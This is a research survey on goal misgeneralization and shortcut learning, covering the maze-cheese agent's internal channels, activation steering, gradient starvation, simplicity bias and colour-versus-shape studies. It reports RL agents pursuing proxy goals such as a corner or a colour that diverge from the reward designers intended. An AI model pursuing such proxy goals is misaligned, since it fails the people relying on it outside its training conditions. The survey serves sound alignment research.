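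They also suggest, on thin evidence, that cheese attracts the mouse more strongly when it is visually close. An efficient agent would use only the number of steps, since walls make straight-line distance irrelevant. But the step and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.886), and the model is still right 81.7% of the time without the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues also fitted the model to 13 networks, with regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. Straight-line distance had no effect in three of these and the opposite effect in one. The effect of the distance from the cheese to the corner is better supported. A greater distance made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese in all 13 networks, and removing this distance from the main model lowered its accuracy to 75.9%.

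### Finding the cheese inside the network

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers called activations, for a total of 32,768. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids while they moved the cheese around a maze. In 11 of the channels, high activations appeared at the grid position that matched the cheese's position in the maze.

A channel can track the cheese's position without affecting what the mouse does, so the researchers tested whether the 11 channels influence its behaviour. They ran the network on one maze but overwrote these channels with activations from another. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behaviour, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should.

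| Source of the new activations | Most likely action at the decision square changed (200 mazes, 11 cheese channels) | Average change in action probabilities (30 mazes, 11 cheese channels) | The same average for 11 randomly chosen channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maze with the cheese in the same place | 11% | 0.88% | 0.60% |
| A maze with the cheese in a different or random place | 40% | 1.26% | 0.54% |

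The difference is large at the decision square, where the position of the cheese matters most, but small when averaged over every square of a maze. Mini and colleagues admit that these averages are weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. The 11% also shows that the channels affect behaviour in some other way, though only weakly.

The researchers then wrote a false cheese position into the network. In channel 55, one of the 11 channels, they set a single activation to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to send the mouse to targets further from the route to the top right corner. The mouse also sometimes ignored the false position, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

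Mini and colleagues compared methods by calculating the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route to a target. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 over all possible targets when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also use the cheese in ways they had not found.

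Their other method works on the whole layer. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is the "cheese vector", which they then added to the network's activations in some proportion α as the mouse moved:

new activations = activations + α × (activations with cheese − activations without cheese)

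With α = −1, the mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese in a sample of 100 mazes. In most of the examples shown, it behaved as if the cheese were not there. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Setting α = +1 had no effect.

Mini and colleagues built a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could get closer to the extreme top right. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, both effects appeared. This suggests that cheese and the corner influence the mouse at least partly separately in this network.

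Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels representations of a goal. The experiments equally support the weaker interpretation that the channels record where the cheese is and later layers decide whether to go there, since writing a false position into the channels would also redirect the mouse in that case. Under both interpretations, the network represents the cheese and uses that information, so we can't assume that this mouse failed to detect the cheese when it walks to an empty corner.

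### Channels that point to the corner

If the network tracks the cheese, something later in it must favour the corner. A student project on the same network looked for it in the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that determine the action. The project began with two mazes that differed by one wall, so the path to the cheese went up in one and right in the other. The total activation of channel 121 was much higher in the maze where the path went up.

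When the total was above 30 and the cheese was in its usual region, the cheese was almost certainly up, and the mouse went up. The mouse still went up in about 95% of mazes with such a total when the cheese was elsewhere, though this usually took it away from the cheese. Channel 73 did the same for moves to the right. When its total was high and the cheese was outside the usual region, going right led to the cheese in about a third of mazes and to the corner in the rest, but the mouse went right in 98% of all these mazes.

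These figures suggest that the last layers were working as they had in training. They favored going up when the total in channel 121 was high, which had been reliable as long as the cheese was near the corner. In those mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner are mostly the same, so a channel that responds to either route would have helped the mouse earn reward. The contingent correlation in the mazes seems to be reflected in channels that don't distinguish between the two routes.

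To test whether channel 121 affects the mouse, the project set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, so the mouse rarely needed to go up. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. This is good evidence that the channel contributes to the error, but the mouse still failed in almost half of the mazes. Many other channels also carry information about direction, so the error has no single location. The project also left open why these channels respond to the route to the corner.

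### What about the agent that only knew one corner?

The evidence from inside the network comes from an agent that had to search a 5 × 5 region, so it doesn't show whether the 1 × 1 network, which always found the cheese on the same square, represents the cheese at all. The CoinRun results are also mixed, because the coin had no measurable effect on the critic but the agent missed fewer coins than the invisible-coin baseline.

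Recent work on other agents offers a tool for this question. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. To find out whether the network represents the number of empty targets, for example, a probe computes a score for each possible number *k*:

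score of *k* = **w**ₖ · **g**

Here **g** is the list of activations and **w**ₖ is a list of weights that the researchers fit for that number. If the right number usually gets the highest score on new boards, the network contains the information in a simple form. Researchers could apply a probe for the position of the cheese to the 1 × 1 network in the same way. If the probe succeeded, they would still need an experiment like the replacement of the 11 channels to show whether the mouse's choices depend on that information.

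Brown and Young model an agent's goals without reading its activations. They assume that a few hidden variables determine which objects the agent prefers, and simulate how training on a given series of objects would change those variables. They fit this model to the behaviour of 298 maze agents with 190 different training histories, and it predicts the choices of agents trained in new ways with good accuracy. Such a model can help a designer anticipate which object an agent will go to, but it does not locate the preference in the network.

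## Why does training favour some features over others?

Even when colour and shape predict the right answer equally well, a trained model may rely on one much more than the other. Training changes a network in many small steps, and some features produce larger changes than others from the first step onwards. This happens even in a model with two adjustable numbers, which is small enough to work through by hand.

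### Two weights that start at zero

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers describing a picture and has to decide whether it shows an exit. Colour is 1 if the picture is green and −1 otherwise. Shape is 0.3 if the picture has an opening and −0.3 otherwise. In training, every exit is green and has an opening, and no other picture has either feature, so either number alone is enough to classify every picture correctly. The features differ only in strength, meaning the size of these numbers. In a real image, a feature might be stronger because it covers more pixels.

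Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each number by an adjustable weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

score = *a* × colour + *b* × shape

probability of "exit" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Both weights start at 0, so the first answer is always 50%. Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the probabilities fit the right answers. For a picture of an exit, the rule is:

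change in weight = learning rate × error × feature

The error is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and the learning rate scales each step. For a picture without an exit, the feature and the direction of the correction both change sign, so the step is the same. The table shows the first three steps with a learning rate of 1.

| Steps | Weight of colour | Weight of shape | Colour's contribution to the score | Shape's contribution | Probability of the right answer |
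|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.260 | 0.867 | 0.078 | 72% |
| 3 | 1.147 | 0.344 | 1.147 | 0.103 | 78% |

Each step multiplies the same error by 1 for colour and by 0.3 for shape, so shape's weight is always 0.3 times colour's. The model then multiplies each weight by its signal, and shape's signal is also 0.3 times colour's, so shape contributes only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times as much to the score. Colour therefore supplies 1/1.09, or about 92%, of the score. In a picture of a grey exit, colour lowers the score about 11 times as much as shape raises it, so the model answers "no exit". For the same reason, it answers "exit" when shown a green apple.

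### More training and a few exceptions

Longer training would not correct this preference. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied logistic regression on data that a straight boundary can divide without error. The loss never reaches a minimum, because larger weights always reduce it a little further. They proved that the ratios between the weights nevertheless converge, and that the boundary approaches the one with the maximum margin, the greatest possible distance to the nearest training example. This happens because the error on an example shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so after a while only the examples nearest the boundary still affect the weights.

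The maximum-margin solution is also the one with the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. In the exit example, this means making *a*² + *b*² as small as possible while

*a* + 0.3*b* ≥ 1

The solution is *a* = 0.917 and *b* = 0.275, and colour's share is again 92%. Shape alone would need a weight of 3.33, more than three times the weight colour alone would need.

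Now suppose the designer adds a few grey exits and green apples, so that colour and shape conflict and only shape is right. These exceptions add a second requirement:

−*a* + 0.3*b* ≥ 1

The smallest weights that satisfy both requirements are *a* = 0 and *b* = 3.33. One exception imposes the same requirement as a thousand, so in the limit colour does not affect the decision, however rare the exceptions are.

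The limit can be a long way off, though. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to it typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps, while the loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1/*t*. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed nearly the same example, with cows and camels for the labels and grass and sand for the misleading colour. If *p* is the share of examples in which colour agrees with the label, they prove that colour's contribution relative to shape's is at most of the order of

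ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / ln *t*

This ratio goes to zero even though the colour weight does not. In the exit example, the colour weight levels off at ½ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and shape comes to dominate only because its weight keeps growing.

Nagarajan and colleagues simplify the mathematics by using the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss. With that loss, the exit example has an exact solution if the steps are small. The next table gives the results for a learning rate of 0.01.

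| Share of exceptions | Level at which the colour weight settles | Steps until the model gets exceptions right | Loss at that point, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | about 1,400 | 40% |
| 2% | 1.95 | about 23,500 | 4% |
| 0.2% | 3.11 | about 263,000 | 0.4% |

With 2% exceptions, the loss falls by 96% before the model classifies any grey exit correctly. A designer who stops training when the loss looks low would probably stop too early. The delay also depends on how much stronger colour is than shape. If they were equally strong, the first step would give shape and colour contributions in the ratio 1 to 0.96, and the model would classify the exceptions correctly immediately.

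Nagarajan and colleagues explain the delay by how the errors change during training. At first, the errors on all examples are about equal, so the average step follows the majority and gives colour a large weight. By the time the exceptions stand out, the errors have become small, so the steps that could correct this weight are small too.

They also tested this with neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. For a second training set, they duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing images ten to one. Duplicates leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged, but the networks trained on the second set relied more on the cue. This happened with both handwritten digits and small photographs, so the effect isn't limited to models with two weights.

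With real images, colour may also keep its influence in the limit. In the exit example, shape has the same clean value in every picture with an opening, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that with real digits, separating more images by shape requires larger weights. Fitting only the few exceptions by shape can therefore take much smaller weights than fitting every image by shape, and the smallest weights come from using colour for the majority and shape for the exceptions. In their theorem, a colour weight of 1 is enough to classify the majority. If fitting the exceptions alone takes a hundredth of the weight needed to fit all images, the final colour weight is at least 0.8, even after infinite training. This is one reason why counting rare examples more heavily during training can fail.

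The training algorithm also affects which features a model favours. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, does not converge to the same limit. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so in the original example without exceptions both weights would grow equally fast. The contributions would then be 1 and 0.3, giving colour 77% of the score instead of 92%. Colour would still determine the prediction whenever the two features conflict.

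### Gradient starvation

In the first table, the updates to both weights depend on the same error. As colour reduces the error, it also shrinks the updates that would strengthen shape. After 100 steps, shape contributes only about 0.4 to the score, compared with about 2.1 if the colour input were missing.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined it more generally, so that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified model of a very wide network when two features differ in strength and occur partly in the same examples.

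The effect can be abrupt. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes and learned a curved boundary. The researchers then moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them. The network now used almost only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, the Adam optimizer and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

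In their best-known test, a network has to tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 91.1% of the training images correctly, but only 23.7% of the test images. This result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because the task's designers mislabelled a quarter of the images. Shape could therefore predict at most 75% of the labels, so colour was the better predictor in training, and any method that maximizes training accuracy would favour it.

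If confidence based on colour prevents the network from learning shape, limiting that confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty for large scores, and test accuracy rose to 68.4%. When they blanked out the digits and left only the colour, the penalized network did as badly as the ordinary one, so it had still learned colour. But it had also learned shape, and it relied on shape when the two conflicted. The result supports their explanation more than it supports using the penalty as a remedy, because training accuracy fell to 70.0% and they had tuned the penalty on the test images, as is usual for this task.

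A similar pattern appeared with a natural correlation in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of about 162,000 training images showed men with blond hair. A network trained to recognize hair colour was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% of the time on blond men, the worst group. With a version of the penalty, accuracy on that group rose to 83.2%. The training set therefore contained the information needed to do better, but standard training made little use of it.

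### When the simpler feature takes over

Training can favour a feature for its simplicity as well as its strength. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A simple feature needs one piece, as when all positive examples lie to the right of a point and all negative ones to the left. A feature that places the two classes in five alternating bands is more complex because it needs four pieces.

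In one experiment, every example had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and each of the 250 predicted the label perfectly. After training, the researchers shuffled the values of some features to see which ones the network used. They measured how well it ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all 249 complex features, but dropped to 0.5 when they shuffled only the simple one.

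The network could have learned the complex features, because without the simple one it used them and classified every example correctly. The same thing happened with images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, 0 for cars and 1 for trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy without it.

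Simplicity can even outweigh accuracy. In another data set, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples from the same source, although they could reach 100% without it. An ordinary held-out test would reveal this problem, but not the one in the green mazes.

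These findings also limit what the two-weight example can explain. The networks did not find a boundary that used all the features, although such a boundary would have a larger margin and the maximum-margin principle for linear models would therefore predict it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues prove for a small network that training can settle on the simple feature even when the complex one separates the classes by a wider margin.

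Green is probably simpler than an exit in this sense. A network can detect green by comparing the colour values of single pixels, but it has to combine information about several pieces of wall to detect an opening. It is hard to be more exact because there is no generally accepted definition of a feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations therefore used partly artificial data sets like the digits and vehicles. The paper offers a rigorous definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than the maze-solving mouse's network.

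### Predictive features and available features

Strength and simplicity both make a feature easier to learn without making it a better predictor. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how much less predictive an easy feature can be before a network stops favouring it. Their inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy feature, which a single layer could extract, and the second half a hard one, which required the network to combine inputs. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The trained network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

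The researchers also trained image networks on coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, they could read colour almost perfectly from the trained network's activations, but shape much less accurately. In some layers, shape was harder to read than it had been before training. Between shape and texture, training favoured shape.

Networks with random weights already showed the same order of colour, shape and texture before training. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that examining an untrained network may be a way to predict which features it will learn that takes little compute. A maze designer could check how easily a simple classifier can read the colour and the position of the exit from an untrained network's activations. This would be a useful warning, though the experiments don't establish how reliable it is for agents.

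In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label. Availability, also called salience, is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They built data sets in which they could set each property independently, then compared how much a network relied on the more available feature with how much the statistically best classifier would. The difference is the network's shortcut bias, on a scale from −1 to 1.

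The networks could use two features, one that was right 90% of the time and another that was less predictive but sometimes many times stronger. When the second feature was strong enough, the networks relied on it more than on the better predictor, and in one example the bias was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias when the less predictive feature was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong. A similar test used images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the information. A standard image network relied too much on the circle when it covered four times the area of the square, even if the square predicted better.

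Their theory gives a rule for how the two properties trade off. In an approximate model of a wide network with one hidden layer of standard non-linear units, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

strength × distance of the class averages from zero

The second factor rises with predictivity. It is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the rule would favour the less predictive feature once it was about 24% stronger. The derivation assumes very little noise, so the 24% figure is only a rough guide. If two features are equally predictive, the rule always favours the more available one.

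Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models have almost no such bias, whereas the linear model in the exit example gave colour 92% of the score. The results differ because each feature in their experiments was sometimes wrong, so no straight boundary could separate the classes perfectly and there was one best pair of weights. In that pair, a feature with a third of the strength gets three times the weight, so strength has no effect on its contribution. If both features are always right, no best pair exists, and each feature's share of the score depends on how the weights grow. Even a linear model therefore favours the stronger feature when a contingent correlation is perfect.

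*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks train, to link shortcut features to the patterns such networks learn fastest. It also finds that its measure of availability rises when the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the right label, so availability measured this way is not independent of predictivity.

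The same paper reports a case in which its measure missed a shortcut. Photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds exposed the network to two shortcuts at once, and the measure could not detect the one the network learned later. Similarly, if maze exits are always green and always in the same corner, a check for the fastest-learned feature might find the colour and miss the position.

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, and salience depends on the network as well as the image. Researchers have to measure whether colour is also more salient than shape to an agent in a maze.

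### A proxy that comes up more often

Langosco and colleagues expect agents, like classifiers, to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended objective or better suited to the network's inductive bias. In reinforcement learning specifically, they add, a proxy goal may also be denser, meaning the agent has more frequent opportunities to achieve it. This matters because an agent may have to take hundreds of actions before it receives any reward, whereas a classifier receives a label for every example.

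In CoinRun, the agent gets the coin once per level but can move right at almost every step. In the keys-and-chests maze, keys are also more frequent than rewards. The critic could turn these frequent events into an early learning signal. Once its value estimate rises whenever the agent picks up a key, PPO makes the actions that led to the key more likely, even if the chest is still far away. Training would then reinforce key collection more often than chest opening, even though the reward function gives no reward for collecting a key.

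Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution. Natural selection favours genetic fitness, yet people care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants, and they can pursue food every day. The paper also cites 2010 work by Singh and colleagues that found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy reward. A dense proxy can therefore help an agent learn, as long as it continues to lead to the objective.

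It is plausible that training favours a proxy because it offers more frequent success, but this was not tested separately. The agent's preference for keys is consistent with this explanation, but keys might also be easier to recognize. To separate the two, an experiment would have to change how often the proxy comes up while keeping its appearance and its correlation with reward the same. Frequency also can't explain a preference for colour in the green-exit mazes, because the agent reaches the exit and the green spot at the same moment. Any advantage for colour there would have to come from its strength or simplicity.

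## Does an agent follow colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at a random spot in a maze, so position could not serve as a proxy. They tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it had to choose between the colour and the shape it knew from training. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually went to the gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the only route to the gem led through the red line.

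In the green-exit mazes, the reward depends on the opening, so colour is clearly the proxy. In this experiment, the goal was both yellow and a line in every training level, and neither feature was more essential. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things. The experiment mainly tests inductive bias, and the agent seems to favour colour over shape.

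### A line that often disappeared

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the original code and found a flaw in the images. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 before the network receives it. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square only 2 or 3 pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half of them and the gem in about 20%. Objects that remained visible covered only 1 to 4 pixels, so the agent had little shape to go by. For these reasons, they consider the original result relatively weak.

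The flaw probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. If the two objects vanished independently and an agent with no preference went to whichever one was visible, it would reach the gem first in about 65% of levels, well short of 89%.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version of the game. Every maze was 5 × 5 squares with no dead ends, and the shapes stayed visible after the image was shrunk. They redrew the objects in pure colours, because the original line and gem were slightly different yellows and the red line contained a few yellow pixels. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting values and the levels it trains on.

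An agent can reach an object by accident, as with the invisible coins in CoinRun. When the researchers put a yellow line and an invisible object in the same maze, the agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. They therefore treated an agent that reached an object first in 80% of attempts as fully preferring it. They measured competence by the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random.

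The original result was replicated in the simpler game. Of the first 100 agents trained on a yellow line, most had a strong preference for the yellow gem over the red line. Several had no preference but still moved through the maze competently.

### From a red line to a green one

The researchers then gave the same 100 agents a choice between the yellow gem and a green line. Many now preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this, because the red and green lines both have the right shape and the wrong colour.

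Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a likely explanation in how computers store colour. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called the red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those channels. The table shows which channels each object is visible in on a black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
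|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | visible | visible | – |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible | – |
| Red line | visible | – | – |
| Green line | – | visible | – |
| Blue line | – | – | visible |

In training, an agent could find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone. If it uses only green and has to choose between the yellow gem and a red line, it can detect only the gem, so it goes to the gem and appears to follow colour. If the line is green instead, both objects are visible and equally bright, but only the line has the familiar shape. The agent may then choose the line and appear to follow shape. For an agent that uses only the red channel, the results would be reversed.

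The researchers trained the first 100 agents on textured backgrounds, which were not evenly spread over the three channels. This may be why so few of the agents preferred the red line to the gem. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines were much more alike.

These agents also had to choose between a red line and a green line. They split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the channel explains why agents choose the gem, those that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They often did, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned the shape as well.

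Another experiment fits the explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal, then offered them a yellow line and a red gem. They expected the agents to choose the yellow line because it looks just like the training line in the red channel. Instead, about half the agents went for the gem, which the researchers say they cannot explain. In other tests, these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, and the researchers suggest that the agents may treat green and blue lines as walls. A yellow line contains green, so some agents might have avoided it for the same reason, but the experiments did not test this.

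### One agent in 512

To study rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so the agents could learn the task in more ways. The researchers tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, using 1,000 levels per pair.

Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as though they ignored the blue channel. Another had no colour preference and was competent in every test. One did worse than random movement when both lines were visible in only one channel.

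The researchers searched a large data set for unusual agents, so it isn't surprising that they found some. But with 1,000 levels per pair, the standard error of a measured preference is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so these are real differences between agents. The rate of one in 512 is much less certain because it is based on a single case.

### Colour and shape in image classifiers

Evidence from classifiers supports colour more strongly, at least when colour and shape predict the label equally well. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They tested the networks on drawings in which the cues conflicted. Three very different kinds of network followed colour almost every time, and the ranking of the cues changed little over ten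 random seeds. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks mainly used size, not shape.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the tendency to follow colour to simplicity. A rule based on colour has a shorter description than one based on shape. They argue that many more settings of a network's adjustable numbers produce the colour rule, which makes training more likely to arrive at it.

Other classifiers favour shape. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, studied a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They showed it an object with two others, one matching its shape and the other its colour, and recorded which one it grouped with the first. It chose the shape match 68% of the time with images from psychology experiments and 97% with photographs from the web.

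That preference depends partly on the training data. Ritter and colleagues note that it reflects how people label natural images. Near the start of training, the average network in their study chose the shape match only 45% of the time on the psychology images. The preference also varied with the random seed. At the end of training, 15 networks had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, but their preference for shape averaged 63% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

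In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues tested networks on images with reversed brightness, which keep an object's shape but change its colours. Networks that performed about equally well on the original images performed very differently on the reversed ones. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks have no built-in preference for shape. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) describes a network that needed fewer examples to learn to name objects by colour than by shape.

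These studies suggest that networks learn colour more easily than shape but can come to rely on shape when their training data favour it. If that carried over to agents, we would expect them to follow colour in mazes where both features predict reward perfectly.

### Crosses, diamonds and rings

Brown and Young found the opposite in their mazes. The goal object in each training maze had a colour (red, blue or black) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Each square of the 8 × 8 maze covered 16 × 16 pixels, so the shapes were coarse but visible.

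The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each. They then trained copies of these agents on a red or black object, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. They trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward. This made 298 agents in total.

The 276 test pairs came from 24 objects, some of which had a new colour (green) or a new shape (circle or hollow diamond). The 89.73% accuracy reported earlier for these agents excludes near-ties, in which the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. It also does not show whether the agents' preferences could have been predicted from their training.

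To compare features, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the objects that shared a colour or shape. In agents with one stage of training and no distractor, shape generally influenced choices more than colour did, but this varied between shapes. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of all, and agents trained on black objects relied on shape instead.

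### What earlier training leaves behind

Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage after learning the new goal. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, pursued crosses but still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, which an agent trained only on the red cross did not have. To check that this was a general pattern, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a given feature with agents trained identically except that another feature replaced it. A feature from the first stage scored much higher in the final agent than in these controls, even though the second stage gave no reward for it.

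A different effect appeared when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses, and a stronger one for red, than an agent trained on the red cross alone. This is probably because the agent already pursued red things when the second stage began, so it could reach many of the new goals without learning about the cross. A dominant feature in a classifier limits the learning of other features in much the same way.

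Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, an animal that has learned to associate one cue, such as a flash of light, with food sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts the food equally well.

Blocking makes training order matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents were often much less likely to value crosses if the cross came second in training. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features. They also found that agents trained on a wider range of features pursued more kinds of object.

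So a designer may not be able to tell from the last stage of training which feature an agent follows. An agent that had previously trained on another task with green goals might go for the green apple even if the exits in its latest mazes had been easy to recognize by shape.

### Calculating a preference from the training history

Brown and Young predict these preferences with the model of hidden variables mentioned earlier, which they call latent policy gradients. It has ten such variables, compared with the agent's 4.8 million adjustable numbers. The value of an object in this model is

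*v* = **φ** · *S***w**

Here **φ** is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the object's colour and shape, **w** is the list of hidden variables, and *S* is a table of numbers that determines how strongly each feature responds to training. *S* is the same for all agents. The researchers fitted it to the agents' behaviour, along with two other numbers. In a maze with one object, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability

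*p* = e^*v* / (1 + e^*v*)

and otherwise run out of time. With two objects, the probability of reaching the first is e^*v*₁ / (1 + e^*v*₁ + e^*v*₂).

The simulated training changes **w** step by step to increase

*p* + τ × *h*(*p*)

where *h*(*p*) is the entropy, which is greatest when the agent is equally likely to reach the goal or miss it. This second term stops the model from becoming certain of success. The gradient is zero when the goal's value is 1/τ, so training ends there. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives the goal a value of 1.43 and the agent an 81% chance of reaching it.

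Training on one object also changes the value of others. If all the hidden variables start at zero, the value of another object is

value = (1/τ) × similarity of the object to the goal / similarity of the goal to itself

The similarity of two objects is the sum of four numbers, one for each pairing of a feature of one object with a feature of the other. These numbers come from multiplying *S* by its transpose. The table shows some of them, rounded to three decimals.

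| | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 4.516 | −0.477 | −0.414 | 0.352 | 0.449 |
| **Blue** | −0.477 | 4.838 | −0.125 | 0.250 | 0.331 |
| **Cross** | −0.414 | −0.125 | 8.882 | −0.792 | −1.456 |
| **Diamond** | 0.352 | 0.250 | −0.792 | 3.500 | −1.178 |
| **Ring** | 0.449 | 0.331 | −1.456 | −1.178 | 6.141 |

The numbers on the diagonal measure how strongly each feature drives generalization. The cross is about twice as strong as red, and the diamond is weaker than red, which matches the behaviour of the agents trained on a red cross and a red diamond.

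Suppose an agent trains on a red cross and then has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring. The similarities are:

red cross with itself: 4.516 − 0.414 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 12.570

blue cross with red cross: −0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 7.866

red ring with red cross: 4.516 − 0.414 + 0.449 − 1.456 = 3.095

The blue cross is therefore worth 1.43 × 7.866 / 12.570, or about 0.90, and the red ring about 0.35. The model predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross first in 50% of attempts, the red ring first in 29% and neither in 21%. When the agent reaches either one, it reaches the blue cross first about 63% of the time.

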